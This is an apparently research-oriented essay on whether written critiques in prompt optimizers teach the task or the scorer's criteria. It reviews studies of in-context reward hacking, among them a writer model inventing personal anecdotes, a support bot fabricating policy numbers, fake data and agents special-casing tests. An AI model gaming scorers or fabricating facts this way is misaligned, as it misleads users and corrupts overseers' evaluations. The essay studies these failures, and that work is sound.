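# Written critiques in prompt optimizers: do they teach the task or the scorer's criteria?

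## What a prompt optimizer is told about its scorer

A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions, tests each version and keeps the versions that score well. The instructions, called the prompt, are ordinary text that describes the job, what to watch for and what form the output should take. People wrote prompts by hand at first, and many still do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the automated version to APE, a 2022 system in which one language model proposed instructions and a simple search kept whichever did best on test questions. This approach takes much less compute than retraining a model's weights, and it produces text that anyone can read.

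A prompt optimizer works in a loop. A model runs the current prompt on a batch of training examples, and a scorer grades the outputs. The scorer may be a test suite, a formula or another language model, called a judge. Another language model, the rewriter, reads the current prompt and whatever the scorer returned, then writes a new version. A rule determines whether the new version is kept. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) uses a fairly typical rule, in which a new prompt joins the pool of candidates only if it scores higher than the prompt it was rewritten from on a small batch of examples. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the best average score on a separate validation set.

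These prompt optimizers all use some kind of score to choose which prompts to keep, but they differ a good deal in what else they pass to the rewriter. If the scorer also returns text, that text influences which prompts the rewriter tries. The extra text usually raises the score faster, but it is less clear whether the resulting prompts do the task better or only score better.

### What comes back with the score

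Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, write the scorer as a function with two outputs:

f(prompt, example) = (score, side information)

The side information is optional and can be a written critique, an error message, a list of which tests passed, or an image of the result. They include it because, they argue, a number shows that a candidate failed but not why. Ren and colleagues similarly call a bare score "non-directional" because it measures how well a candidate did without indicating what to change.

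A rewriter that sees only scores can still infer some of the scorer's criteria. OPRO, an optimizer that Ren and colleagues describe, shows the rewriter a list of earlier prompts with their scores. If adding one sentence raised the score from 0.6 to 0.8, the rewriter can guess that the scorer gives points for whatever the sentence asked for. It can infer a good part of the criteria this way, but only over many trials.

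Richer feedback can include sub-scores, which split the total by criterion, and two kinds of trace. An execution trace records what the system did, including its reasoning, tool calls and outputs. An evaluation trace records how the scorer arrived at the score, such as which criteria failed and the judge's reasons. The GEPA paper distinguishes text the model produces from text the environment produces while computing a reward, such as a compiler error that precedes a score of zero. GEPA's feedback function returns this evaluation text along with the score.

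An execution trace mostly shows how the model did the task. If the model searched the wrong database, a rewriter that sees the trace can fix that without learning anything new about how the scorer awards points. An evaluation trace gives information about the scorer. Many optimizers pass both traces to the rewriter, so when such an optimizer beats a score-only version, the improvement could come from either trace.

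### A support reply that scores 0.6

The following example is invented. A company uses a language model to answer customer emails and scores each reply out of 1.0. The scorer gives 0.4 for a correct answer, and 0.2 each for citing a policy number, for apologizing and for staying under 120 words. One reply gets 0.6. A reply can lose exactly 0.4 in four ways:

| Correct (0.4) | Policy number (0.2) | Apology (0.2) | Under 120 words (0.2) | Total |
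|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| yes | no | no | yes | 0.6 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 0.6 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 0.6 |

A rewriter that receives only the 0.6 has to guess which of these cases produced it. If the answer was wrong, the model is misinforming customers. In the other cases, the answer is right but the reply has two smaller faults, which need very different edits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring in general as a kind of compression that maps different behaviors to the same score. For example, a flawed scorer might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark.

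Now suppose the scorer also returns a critique pointing out that the reply cites no policy number and does not apologize. The rewriter no longer has to guess what the scorer rewards, so it adds two lines to the prompt, one asking for an apology and one requiring a policy number in every reply. The model has no list of policies to consult, so it makes up a number. The scorer checks only that a number is present, and the score reaches 1.0. The customer's answer was already correct, but now it also cites a policy that does not exist.

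The critique was entirely accurate. It restored details that the scorer had computed and then combined into a single number, but it could not make up for checks the scorer never ran.

### Intended reward, proxy reward and the gap between them

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, provides terms for what went wrong. The intended reward is what an output is worth for the task that people actually want done. The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer works with. Average each of them over the examples and over the outputs that a given prompt produces, and the gap is

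g = average proxy reward − average intended reward

A positive gap means that the scorer overrates the work. In the invented example, suppose the company's support manager would value the original reply at 0.7 and the one with the made-up policy number at 0.3. The proxy rose from 0.6 to 1.0 while the intended reward fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so the gap went from −0.1 to 0.7. (Wang, Tian and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their gap has the opposite sign.) The subtraction is meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale. Nobody observes the intended reward directly, but expert reviewers or separately written tests can approximate it, with some error.

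A scorer's errors do harm when they favor some outputs over others, because selection then moves toward the outputs that the scorer overrates. This happens even if the optimizer has no information about the error, since it only has to keep whatever scores well. An error that is the same for every output is harmless. If a judge adds 0.1 to the correct score of every reply, it still ranks the replies as a perfect scorer would, and an optimizer that keeps the highest-ranked prompts keeps the right ones.

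The sign to look for is a score that rises while an independent measure of the task falls, which Wahi uses as a working signal of over-optimization. In a milder version, the score rises while task quality stays flat. The results are no worse, but the people running the optimizer wrongly believe they have improved.

Wahi also works through a small example exactly, without a language model. It has five possible outputs, each with a starting probability, a true value and a score, and Wahi models prompt rewriting as a limited shift in the probabilities. When the scorer overrates poor outputs that are rare, optimizing raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.79 and the average true value from 0.31 to 0.60, so the outputs improve even though the gap between score and true value widens. When the scorer overrates a worthless output that is already common, the same procedure raises the score from 0.75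 to 0.87 while the true value drops from 0.31 to 0.04. The example can't be used to estimate how often real optimizers face either situation. But the score rises in both, and by more in the one where the true value also rises, so anyone watching only the score would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Criteria leakage and answer leakage

Feedback can pass on the stated criteria, a judge's unstated habits, or the answers to particular examples.

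Stated criteria are those a rubric or test suite openly gives points for. They cause problems when they are incomplete. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models the true reward as a weighted sum of explicit criteria, which are in the rubric, and implicit ones, which are not. It shows that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the omitted criteria. "The policy number must exist" is an example of an implicit criterion.

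Training against an incomplete rubric can make a model's responses worse overall, even when judges apply the rubric well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained against a medical rubric with the same model before training. Frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. The training changed the model's weights, which may allow larger changes in behavior than editing a prompt does, so the size of the reversal might not carry over to prompt optimizers.

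Unstated habits are a judge's preferences that nobody wrote into the rubric, such as a preference for long answers or certain vocabulary. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into a judge, which let them reproduce how models learn to exploit such biases during training. A critique can unintentionally pass on a habit, because a judge that favors a phrase may cite its absence as the reason for a low score. Withholding critiques may not keep the habit out of the prompts, because selecting on the score alone also favors prompts that happen to suit it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that a contract-review optimizer found a judge's unstated preference for certain keywords.

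Criteria leakage occurs when feedback passes the scorer's criteria to the rewriter, which can then write prompts that meet them directly. The criteria may be written down or implicit in how the scorer assigns scores.

Answer leakage is a different problem, in which the correct answers to particular training examples end up in the prompt. It can happen in many tasks because a scorer often needs the answers to grade. In the GEPA paper's formal setup, each training example comes with material for the evaluator, such as a reference answer, a rubric or unit tests. If the feedback quotes this material, the rewriter sees it. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found that nearly half of their winning prompt was a memorized answer key.

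*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a similar drift in an optimizer that revises guidelines for writing prompts. Without constraints, the optimizer arrived at guidelines that encouraged the prompt writer to include the reference answer in the prompt, which it had not done at the start. The remedy was to cap the overlap between prompt and answer and use a list of phrases that typically introduce an answer, but some paraphrased answers still went undetected.

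Answer leakage is fairly easy to spot by reading the prompt, since a list of facts about specific training questions looks out of place in general instructions. Criteria leakage is harder to spot because an instruction like "Cite a policy number in every reply" looks like a sensible workplace rule.

### Whether the rewriter should know the criteria

There are two ways to view this disclosure. One is that the criteria are the specification. A rewriter that isn't given the 120-word limit will produce prompts for 150-word replies, so giving it the limit is ordinary instruction. The other is that the criteria stand in for something broader and harder to measure, and a rewriter that is given them can satisfy them more easily than it can do the job.

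Economists had this argument about school exams well before prompt optimizers existed. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) concluded that the best policy depends on how hard learning is and how expensive monitoring is, and that students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test requires. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), makes the case with traffic police. If there are few police, announcing their locations is better because it at least prevents speeding on those roads, but if there are many, keeping their locations secret gets drivers to obey the limit everywhere.

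*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* models a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and is tempted to do only that one. Keeping the worker unsure which task will earn more reduces the temptation but exposes the worker to income risk. The rewriter in a prompt optimizer has no income, so the drawback of vagueness about the scorer would more likely be wasted trials.

Experiments with language models give some support to each view. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a model played a game that it could win only by committing to a target site together with the site's token. Adding one sentence that explained this rule cut the number of games with a false verdict from 18 of 59 to 0 of 58. The number of games in which the model attempted the winning move rose from 4 to 42. The criterion in that game was the task itself, so the model had no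 easier goal to pursue instead.

Coding tests match the task they measure less perfectly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark of how readily coding agents exploit tests, found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered performance on the ordinary problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored that performance, but did not stop them from special-casing, which means writing code that handles only the tested inputs.

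Both views can be right about the same scorer. In the support example, the word limit is exactly what the company wants, and disclosing it does no harm. But the policy number is a stand-in for a well-founded answer, and the invented references appeared because it was disclosed.

### New examples under the same scorer, and independent evaluation

Suppose the company tries the optimized prompt on 500 new emails about different problems, uses the same scorer, and the replies again average 1.0. Answers copied from the training emails cannot explain that result, because they wouldn't help with the new ones. But the replies still contain invented policy numbers, and the scorer still gives 0.2 for each. Testing on new examples with the same scorer therefore shows whether the prompt carries over to new inputs, but not whether the score still reflects how well the task is done.

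For that, the company needs an independent evaluation, meaning a measure of the intended task that played no part in the optimization, such as having staff look up each policy number. Wahi's framework paper distinguishes fresh inputs from a separate evaluator because they expose different problems. Fresh inputs graded by the same biased judge can expose memorized cases but miss a shortcut that works on every input. A second evaluator can expose a shortcut peculiar to the original judge, but testing it on only the same sort of inputs gives little evidence of how the prompt would do on others. Using a different model as the second judge doesn't guarantee independence, because several language models may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the work improved.

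## Essays revised against a judge's comments

In the simplest loop with written feedback, one language model writes a text, another scores it and comments on it, and the first revises it. The loop has no reusable prompt. Wahi points out that a bad revision in such a loop may affect only one answer, while a bad instruction in a shared prompt can affect a class of later answers, as happened with the contract-review prompts that took on a judge's vocabulary. The simple loop is easier to study, though, because people can read and grade every draft. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) hired people to do this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, which gave them an independent evaluation to compare with the judge's scores.

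### Three ratings of every draft

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. They used GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) and GPT-4, and in each run the same model was both writer and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge commented on the essay and scored it, and the writer used the comments and scores to produce a new draft. Each run had five such rounds. Every essay was run under four settings, which varied how much of the earlier exchange the writer and the judge could see, for a total of 92 runs per model.

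The rubric had four items, each scored from 1 to 10: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, detail, and style. Graders also gave an overall score. The writer and the judge both had the rubric from the start. The judge had instructions to suggest improvements even if the essay was already good, so its comments nearly always pushed the writer to change something.

The judge in the loop, an "offline" judge, and human graders each rated every draft. The judge in the loop had access to earlier drafts and its own earlier feedback. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it received one essay at a time and had no influence on the writer. For the human ratings, Pan and colleagues recruited 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and three of them graded each essay with the same rubric. No one graded two versions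 from the same run, so the graders couldn't reward an essay for having changed.

### Higher scores for invented anecdotes

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. That judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the human graders did. By the last round, its scores had leveled off but were still high, while the human scores had fallen. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. Pan and colleagues call this pattern in-context reward hacking because it arises without any change to the model's weights.

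They plot the average scores without tabulating them, but their appendix prints two complete runs with the judge's scores for each item. In these runs the judge also scored originality, so the items add up to a total out of 50:

| Run | Original | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, essay on leading a school team | 29 | 38 | 43 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
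| GPT-4, essay on happiness | 32 | 40 | 46 | 50 | 49 | 49 |

The appendix has no human scores for these two essays, so the runs show what the judge rewarded but not how wrong its scores were.

In the GPT-3.5 run, draft 3 repeats draft 2 word for word, yet its total score fell from 43 to 40. Three-point differences in this run are therefore probably noise, although the initial rise from 29 is too large to dismiss as noise. The judge's comments on draft 3 called for specifics about how the student had inspired the team and for more on the student's "leadership philosophy." The next draft added two general sentences, one of which described the experience as the foundation of "my leadership philosophy," but nothing specific about what the student had done. The mark for detail still rose from 7 to 8.

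The GPT-4 run is more troubling. The original essay was a page of general advice about being happy. When the judge asked for personal anecdotes, the writer made up a lonely semester in college. When the judge asked for more, the writer made up a best friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer, and the judge gave full marks on every item. The support reply with the made-up policy number had a similar problem, but here the false information is about an applicant's life.

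The human graders couldn't have caught this, since each saw only one version of the essay and had no reason to doubt that Lisa existed. Pan and colleagues deliberately gave people and judges the same rubric so that any gap would come from how the judge applied it. The human scores therefore don't measure what the rubric leaves out, such as whether the story is true. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5 overall, and human scores for its essays trended upward in the later drafts. Those drafts may well have been better written, but they weren't necessarily better application essays.

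The scores for individual items show where the judge went wrong. With GPT-3.5, conventions was the only item on which the judge's scores and the human graders' scores both kept rising. On the other items, the human scores stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few rounds. Grammar probably leaves less room for interpretation than depth or style.

### Why a shared history might matter

In the four settings, the writer and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this, because the pair that saw one round each had less to read than the mismatched pairs and still showed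 a gap.

Pan and colleagues suggest that as the shared conversation grows, the two roles come to misread the rubric in the same way. At least three more specific explanations can be tested against their results.

One possible explanation is that the writer learned the judge's criteria from the comments. The writer already had the rubric, so the comments could only add the judge's own reading of it. The phrase "leadership philosophy" shows that the comments did affect the drafts. But the writer received comments in all four settings, and only two produced a significant gap. If the writer had learned what this particular model scores highly, the offline judge, a fresh copy of the same model, should also have overrated the drafts. With GPT-3.5, its scores stayed close to the human graders' scores.

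The offline result is also evidence against a simple version of the idea that the writer and judge share one model's habits. If both had a fixed preference for a certain kind of prose, it should have shown up in the offline scores. The result is still consistent with a shared misreading that develops only during the conversation, which is roughly what Pan and colleagues propose.

Alternatively, the judge may have been anchored by its own earlier comments. If those comments called for more reflection, the judge may give a revision credit for complying, while a fresh judge has no such request in its context. This explanation fits the offline result well but the mismatched settings less well, because a judge that had three earlier rounds in context should have been at least as anchored when the writer had only one.

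Anchoring on the original essay's mediocre score would probably have had the opposite effect, making the judge underrate the later drafts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave a random low score as its previous mark. Seven models rated the same texts lower with the note, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The note contained no comments, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether judges reward writers for following their advice.

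The shared-history effect itself is also uncertain. Each setting had only 23 essays, and a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not show that the two gaps differ.

The design separates the effect of the ongoing exchange from the effect of using a language model as a judge, since the offline judge is the same model without the exchange. It can't show which part of the exchange matters, because the earlier drafts, comments and scores were removed together. It also can't show whether the two roles need to be the same model, because one model always filled both.

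The experiment's main limitation for the question of written critiques is that it had no score-only arm. The judge always sent comments and scores together. A writer that received only scores might have raised them just as far, more slowly, or not at all. The experiment therefore shows that a loop with critiques can raise a score without improving the text, but it doesn't show that the critiques caused the increase.

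A concurrent study suggests that a feedback loop can go wrong even without written critiques. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, as measured with simulated users. The tweets became more toxic, a side effect that the loop didn't measure.

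### Translations corrected with and without a reference

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found similar inflation when models revised their own translations for ten rounds. At each step, the model was given only the latest translation or feedback, so the inflation doesn't require a long shared history. A graduate student graded a sample of translations from Yoruba to English on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Gemini by 9.6 and 17.6. The human scores did not measurably improve. Unlike the essay experiment, this one kept a revision only if the model's own score for it went up, which could inflate scores even if the feedback had no effect on the writing.

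Xu and colleagues then replaced the model's own feedback with comments from a separate program that had access to a correct reference translation. The program identified the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. In one example, the source sentence is about mice that used to be diabetic, and GPT-4 had translated it as rats that had developed diabetes. After two revisions with its own feedback, the score GPT-4 gave its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11. With the outside comments, the human score rose from −11 to −1.

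Translation quality also rose across the test set, according to an automatic measure that compares each translation with the reference. This evaluation isn't fully independent, because the feedback program used the reference too. But the human scores in the example also show improvement, which suggests that comments can improve the work itself when their source has information the writer lacks.

### Results with newer models

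Pan and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models may be less prone to this kind of hacking needs newer evidence, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. In the closest recent experiment, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, wrote complete data science projects. They revised them twice using scores and comments on a 26-item rubric, given either by another model or by themselves. As in the essay experiment, the writers had the rubric from the start. The graders saw only the current submission and a report of whether its code ran, so they were more like Pan and colleagues' offline judge.

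On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored itself 37 points higher than the others did, while Opus 5.5 scored itself 7 points lower. Some of this variation reflects how strictly each model grades everyone rather than self-preference. Still, the strongest models in the experiment did not inflate their own grades.

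Alexander also included a comparison that the essay experiment lacked, in which writers revised with the same extra time but no feedback. The average mark from the six models other than the writer rose from 58% to 65% without feedback and to 73% with it. Much of the difference came from Haiku 4.5, which reached 8% without feedback and 45% with it. Haiku had been generating fake data, which scores zero under the rubric, and the graders pointed this out in their comments. Still, 7 of its 21 final projects used values typed into the script. Excluding Haiku, the averages were 74% without feedback and 78% with it, and for Opus 5.5 they were 93% and 94%. For the strongest writers, most of the apparent benefit of critiques came from having more time.

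These percentages may not reflect better analysis, because no people rated the revised projects. Alexander acknowledges that writers may simply have targeted the rubric. When he planted a wrong main finding in one high-scoring project, the average mark fell only from 95% to 92%.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured how much judges overrated code compared with unit tests. The inflation was 0.588 when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged its own candidates, and 0.378 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same candidates. Size may not explain the difference, because the larger model was not judging its own work. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, which would make a small gap between judge and human scores less reassuring.

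Some newer results are more favorable to critiques. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compared revisions guided by a critique with revisions that took the same number of steps without one. Comments from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved performance on a meeting-planning benchmark by about 10 percentage points. The benchmark scored the results, not the model that wrote the comments, so the gain can't come from matching the critic's preferences.

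The information given to the judge may matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the material the answers had to respect. On instruction following and question answering, the final answers were worse than the first ones. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round. It still occurred with a judge from a second model family, and when the judge was given the user's request but not the constraints.

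## Textual gradients in ProTeGi and TextGrad, and what happens when the feedback is wrong

Critiques can also guide edits to a prompt that a model will use on many inputs. Two optimizers, ProTeGi and TextGrad, model this process on gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. They treat a critique as the direction in which to edit the prompt and call it a textual gradient. If the analogy held, critiques based on wrong answers should make prompts worse. When researchers tested this, the prompts were mostly about as good as before, which makes it less clear what the critiques contribute.

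### How ProTeGi edits a prompt

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi and tested it on tasks in which a model sorts text into two categories. It needs a first draft of the prompt and some examples with correct labels. Each round has five steps:

1. The model runs the prompt on 64 examples, and the program collects the ones the model got wrong.
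2. A language model acting as critic receives the prompt and four of the errors at a time, and gives four reasons why the prompt could have failed. These reasons are the textual gradients.
3. A rewriter edits the prompt once for each reason.
4. A language model paraphrases each new prompt twice, to add candidates with the same meaning in different words.
5. The program tests a random selection of the candidates and keeps the best four for the next round.

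Keeping four prompts instead of one is a form of beam search, and it means that one bad edit doesn't ruin the run. Testing every candidate on all the data would be expensive, so the program spends more of its tests on promising candidates. One version always tests the candidate with the highest value of

average score so far + c × √(log t / N)

Here N is the number of examples the program has already tested that candidate on, t counts the rounds of testing, and c controls how strongly the program favors candidates it has tested on few examples.

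The four tasks were to detect hate speech, false statements, sarcasm in Arabic, and jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. On average, the optimized prompts beat the originals by 15.3% and beat prompts from a search that only paraphrased, without critiques, by 3.9%. In a separate comparison with 12 runs per method, accuracy on jailbreaks was 0.81 with critiques and 0.76 with paraphrasing alone, but the other three tasks differed by only one or two points. Much of ProTeGi's improvement on those three tasks may therefore come from generating and testing many candidates.

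The edits don't always follow sensibly from the errors, either. In one example, a user asked for a list of child grooming techniques for a school project. The human label was "jailbreak attack," which the model had missed. The critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the rewriter produced a prompt for detecting messages about child grooming, which is a different task. In a hate speech example, the rewriter seems to have redefined hate speech from its own knowledge rather than from the critique. The testing step exists partly to discard edits like these.

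### The same steps in calculus and in words

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analogy to systems in which the output of one model call feeds into another. The method is easiest to understand by comparing it with the calculus it imitates.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answer 3θ when the correct answer is 6. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the squared difference between the two answers. At θ = 1, the answer is 3 and the loss is 9. The loss changes at a rate of 2(3 − 6) = −6 per unit of the answer, and the answer changes at a rate of 3 per unit of θ. The chain rule multiplies these rates to give −18, the rate at which the loss changes per unit of θ. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this rate from θ. With a step size of 0.05, θ rises from 1 to 1.9, the answer rises to 5.7, and the loss falls to 0.09.

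TextGrad has a written counterpart for each part of this procedure:

| Purpose | Calculus | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error | Loss L for the answer y | Written evaluation of the answer |
| Find how the answer should change | ∂L/∂y | Critique of the answer, based on the evaluation |
| Find how the setting should change | ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂θ | Critique of the prompt, based on the question, the answer and the critique of the answer |
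| Make the change | θ − step size × ∂L/∂θ | New prompt that takes the critique into account |

ProTeGi critiques the prompt directly from a set of errors. TextGrad first critiques the answer, then uses that critique to derive a critique of the prompt, imitating the chain rule. It can pass critiques back through every call in a longer chain of model calls in the same way.

Textual gradients resemble numerical gradients only loosely. They have no step size, and Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how much of the prompt to change. Summing numerical gradients across examples cancels opposing values, but TextGrad concatenates the critiques and leaves the rewriter to resolve any contradictions. *When Gradients Collide* (2026) notes that standard methods for resolving conflicts between gradients need numerical vectors, so they don't apply to critiques. A small enough gradient descent step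 lowers the loss on the data used to compute the gradient, but a revision based on a critique may not. In their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore kept a new prompt only if it did better on a validation set.

TextGrad used GPT-4o to write critiques and improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. After 12 rounds with three training examples each, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school math, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. DSPy, an optimizer that in this comparison added worked examples to the prompt and used no critiques, did equally well on math and word sorting. The optimized math prompt included instructions to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check the calculations, which could have been written without seeing any of the model's mistakes.

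### Where the scorer's criteria enter

The written evaluation that starts the process can state the scorer's criteria directly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to design drug molecules, with one program scoring how tightly each molecule should bind to its target and another scoring how much it resembled a usable drug. The critic's instructions named both scores, gave the values that counted as good, and specified how much more one mattered than the other. The resulting molecules had binding scores similar to those of approved drugs and better scores for druglikeness. Because TextGrad was optimizing those scores, they are weak evidence that the molecules would make better drugs. A separate program, which provides a more independent check, predicted similar safety for the two groups, but nobody tested the molecules in a laboratory.

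Reference answers can also reveal the scorer's criteria. ProTeGi's critic sees which examples the model got wrong, and from these it can infer what the people who labeled the data count as sarcasm or hate speech. If the labels are good, learning their criteria is close to learning the task itself.

But a critic that has seen the answers can also give advice that can't be followed without them. In one of TextGrad's examples, the model counted three yams as one vegetable and arrived at a total of 7 instead of 9. The critic sensibly suggested that the prompt require the model to state each quantity, but it also suggested that the model verify each step against "known correct values," which the model wouldn't have in ordinary use. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) print a prompt with the same problem from *STEVE*, a method built on TextGrad. The prompt had grown over 12 rounds of edits and included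 an instruction to check the conclusion against a known correct answer.

The third route is a comment on the output, which can include details of the scoring as well as the task. In another TextGrad example, the model correctly counted eight animals, but the comment on its answer recommended a shorter reply so that the answer-checking function would run faster. TextGrad then passed this comment to the critic of the prompt as the problem to solve. The advice was harmless, but it concerned only the scoring software.

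The critic's instructions encourage this focus. The TextGrad template that Xu, Li and colleagues reproduce in their appendix includes the sentence "Our only goal is to improve the above metric, and nothing else." A critic that follows it will disregard any part of the intended task that the metric omits. Developers can also give the critic a specification of the task. In *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026), which used TextGrad for comparison, the critic assessed the prompt against such a specification as well as the observed feedback.

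### Training on wrong answers

Numerical gradients depend on a correct target. If the model in the calculus example trained toward 0 when the right answer was 6, one step would lower θ from 1 to 0.1 and the answer from 3 to 0.3, raising the loss against the right answer from 9 to about 32.5. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wrong answers do similar damage to textual gradients.

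The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and three sets of hard problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions. The other two come from the BIG-Bench Extra Hard benchmark. In Web of Lies, characters make claims about who is lying, and the model must work out whether three of them tell the truth. Multistep Arithmetic requires reasoning with invented math operators. In each run, the optimizer went through 30 training questions once, in batches of three.

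In some runs, Melcer and colleagues replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. They shifted each GPQA answer to the next option, made up random answers for Web of Lies, and added a random number to each arithmetic answer. In other runs they left the answers out, so the critic saw only the questions and the model's responses. They ran each setting 30 times with every new prompt accepted automatically, and another five times with validation. In the validated runs, the optimizer wrote three candidates per batch and accepted the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 further questions. Validation uses many more model calls, and the paper's experiments cost about $42,500 even with so few validated runs.

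Wrong answers caused no significant drop in test accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. The lowest p-value was about 0.20, against a threshold of 0.0125. Missing answers lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in the unvalidated runs but had no significant effect elsewhere.

A null result is only as informative as the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the power was 0.79 for each unvalidated comparison and only 0.12 for each validated one. Melcer and colleagues also report, for each benchmark, a 0.96 chance that at least one of its four comparisons would detect a large effect if all four had one. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a large drop in unvalidated runs. It provides very little evidence about validated runs, and could easily have missed smaller drops in either.

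Missing answers did more harm than wrong ones, possibly because even a random answer shows the critic what kind of answer a puzzle normally has. Claude often answered "unknown" instead of solving these puzzles, and a critic with no reference answer would have little basis for calling that a mistake.

Other results count against the analogy to gradients. Replacing the sequence of critiques with a single request to improve the prompt made a significant difference in only one case, unvalidated runs on Web of Lies, where the sequence did better. When Melcer and colleagues continued training for 100 steps on the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions stopped improving after the first pass. A neural network trained for that long on so little data would normally memorize the answers. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the optimizer also failed to teach them to the model.

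### General advice and lucky prompts

Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that prompt optimization mostly helps with format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to avoid a length limit. A critic can recommend these even when the reference answer is wrong. The experiment also can't rule out that the critic recognized some wrong reference answers and disregarded them.

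Further runs partly support this explanation. Accuracy rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic when a model was asked to improve the prompt without any examples or feedback. Asking it to rephrase the prompt without changing the meaning didn't help. But critiques of actual outputs did better than the request without examples or feedback on Multistep Arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies. Seeing the model's work was evidently useful on those tasks, even if the accuracy of the reference answers mattered less.

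In a follow-up on Web of Lies, writing five candidates per batch and keeping the best produced better prompts than accepting every edit, but writing one candidate and rejecting it if it failed to improve did not. Validation seems to have helped here mainly by giving the optimizer more chances to find a good prompt. Errors in the validation answers could then matter more than errors in the critiques, because they affect which prompt the optimizer keeps. Melcer and colleagues found some sign of this on Multistep Arithmetic, where wrong validation answers reduced accuracy (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025), but the result needs repeating because each setting had only five runs.

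Critiques can therefore raise a score without giving the rewriter any specific information about the task or the scorer. If the resulting edit is "work step by step," a higher score isn't evidence of criteria leakage or that the optimizer learned much about the problem.

That conclusion may not extend far beyond tasks with exact answers, which all three benchmarks have. When a judge with a rubric comments that a reply cites no policy number, the rewriter can turn the comment directly into an instruction. False comments of that kind would probably do more damage than a wrong answer to a science question, and true ones would reveal more of the criteria. Other researchers have run ProTeGi with model judges on law exam answers, which are closer to that situation.

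### A false instruction that raised accuracy

In another set of runs, Melcer and colleagues used a judge that had no access to the reference answers. The judge commented on each answer and, in some runs, also graded it from 0 to 100. The reference answers served only to improve the judge's own prompt. One of these runs produced an especially successful prompt for Web of Lies, and the researchers traced where it came from.

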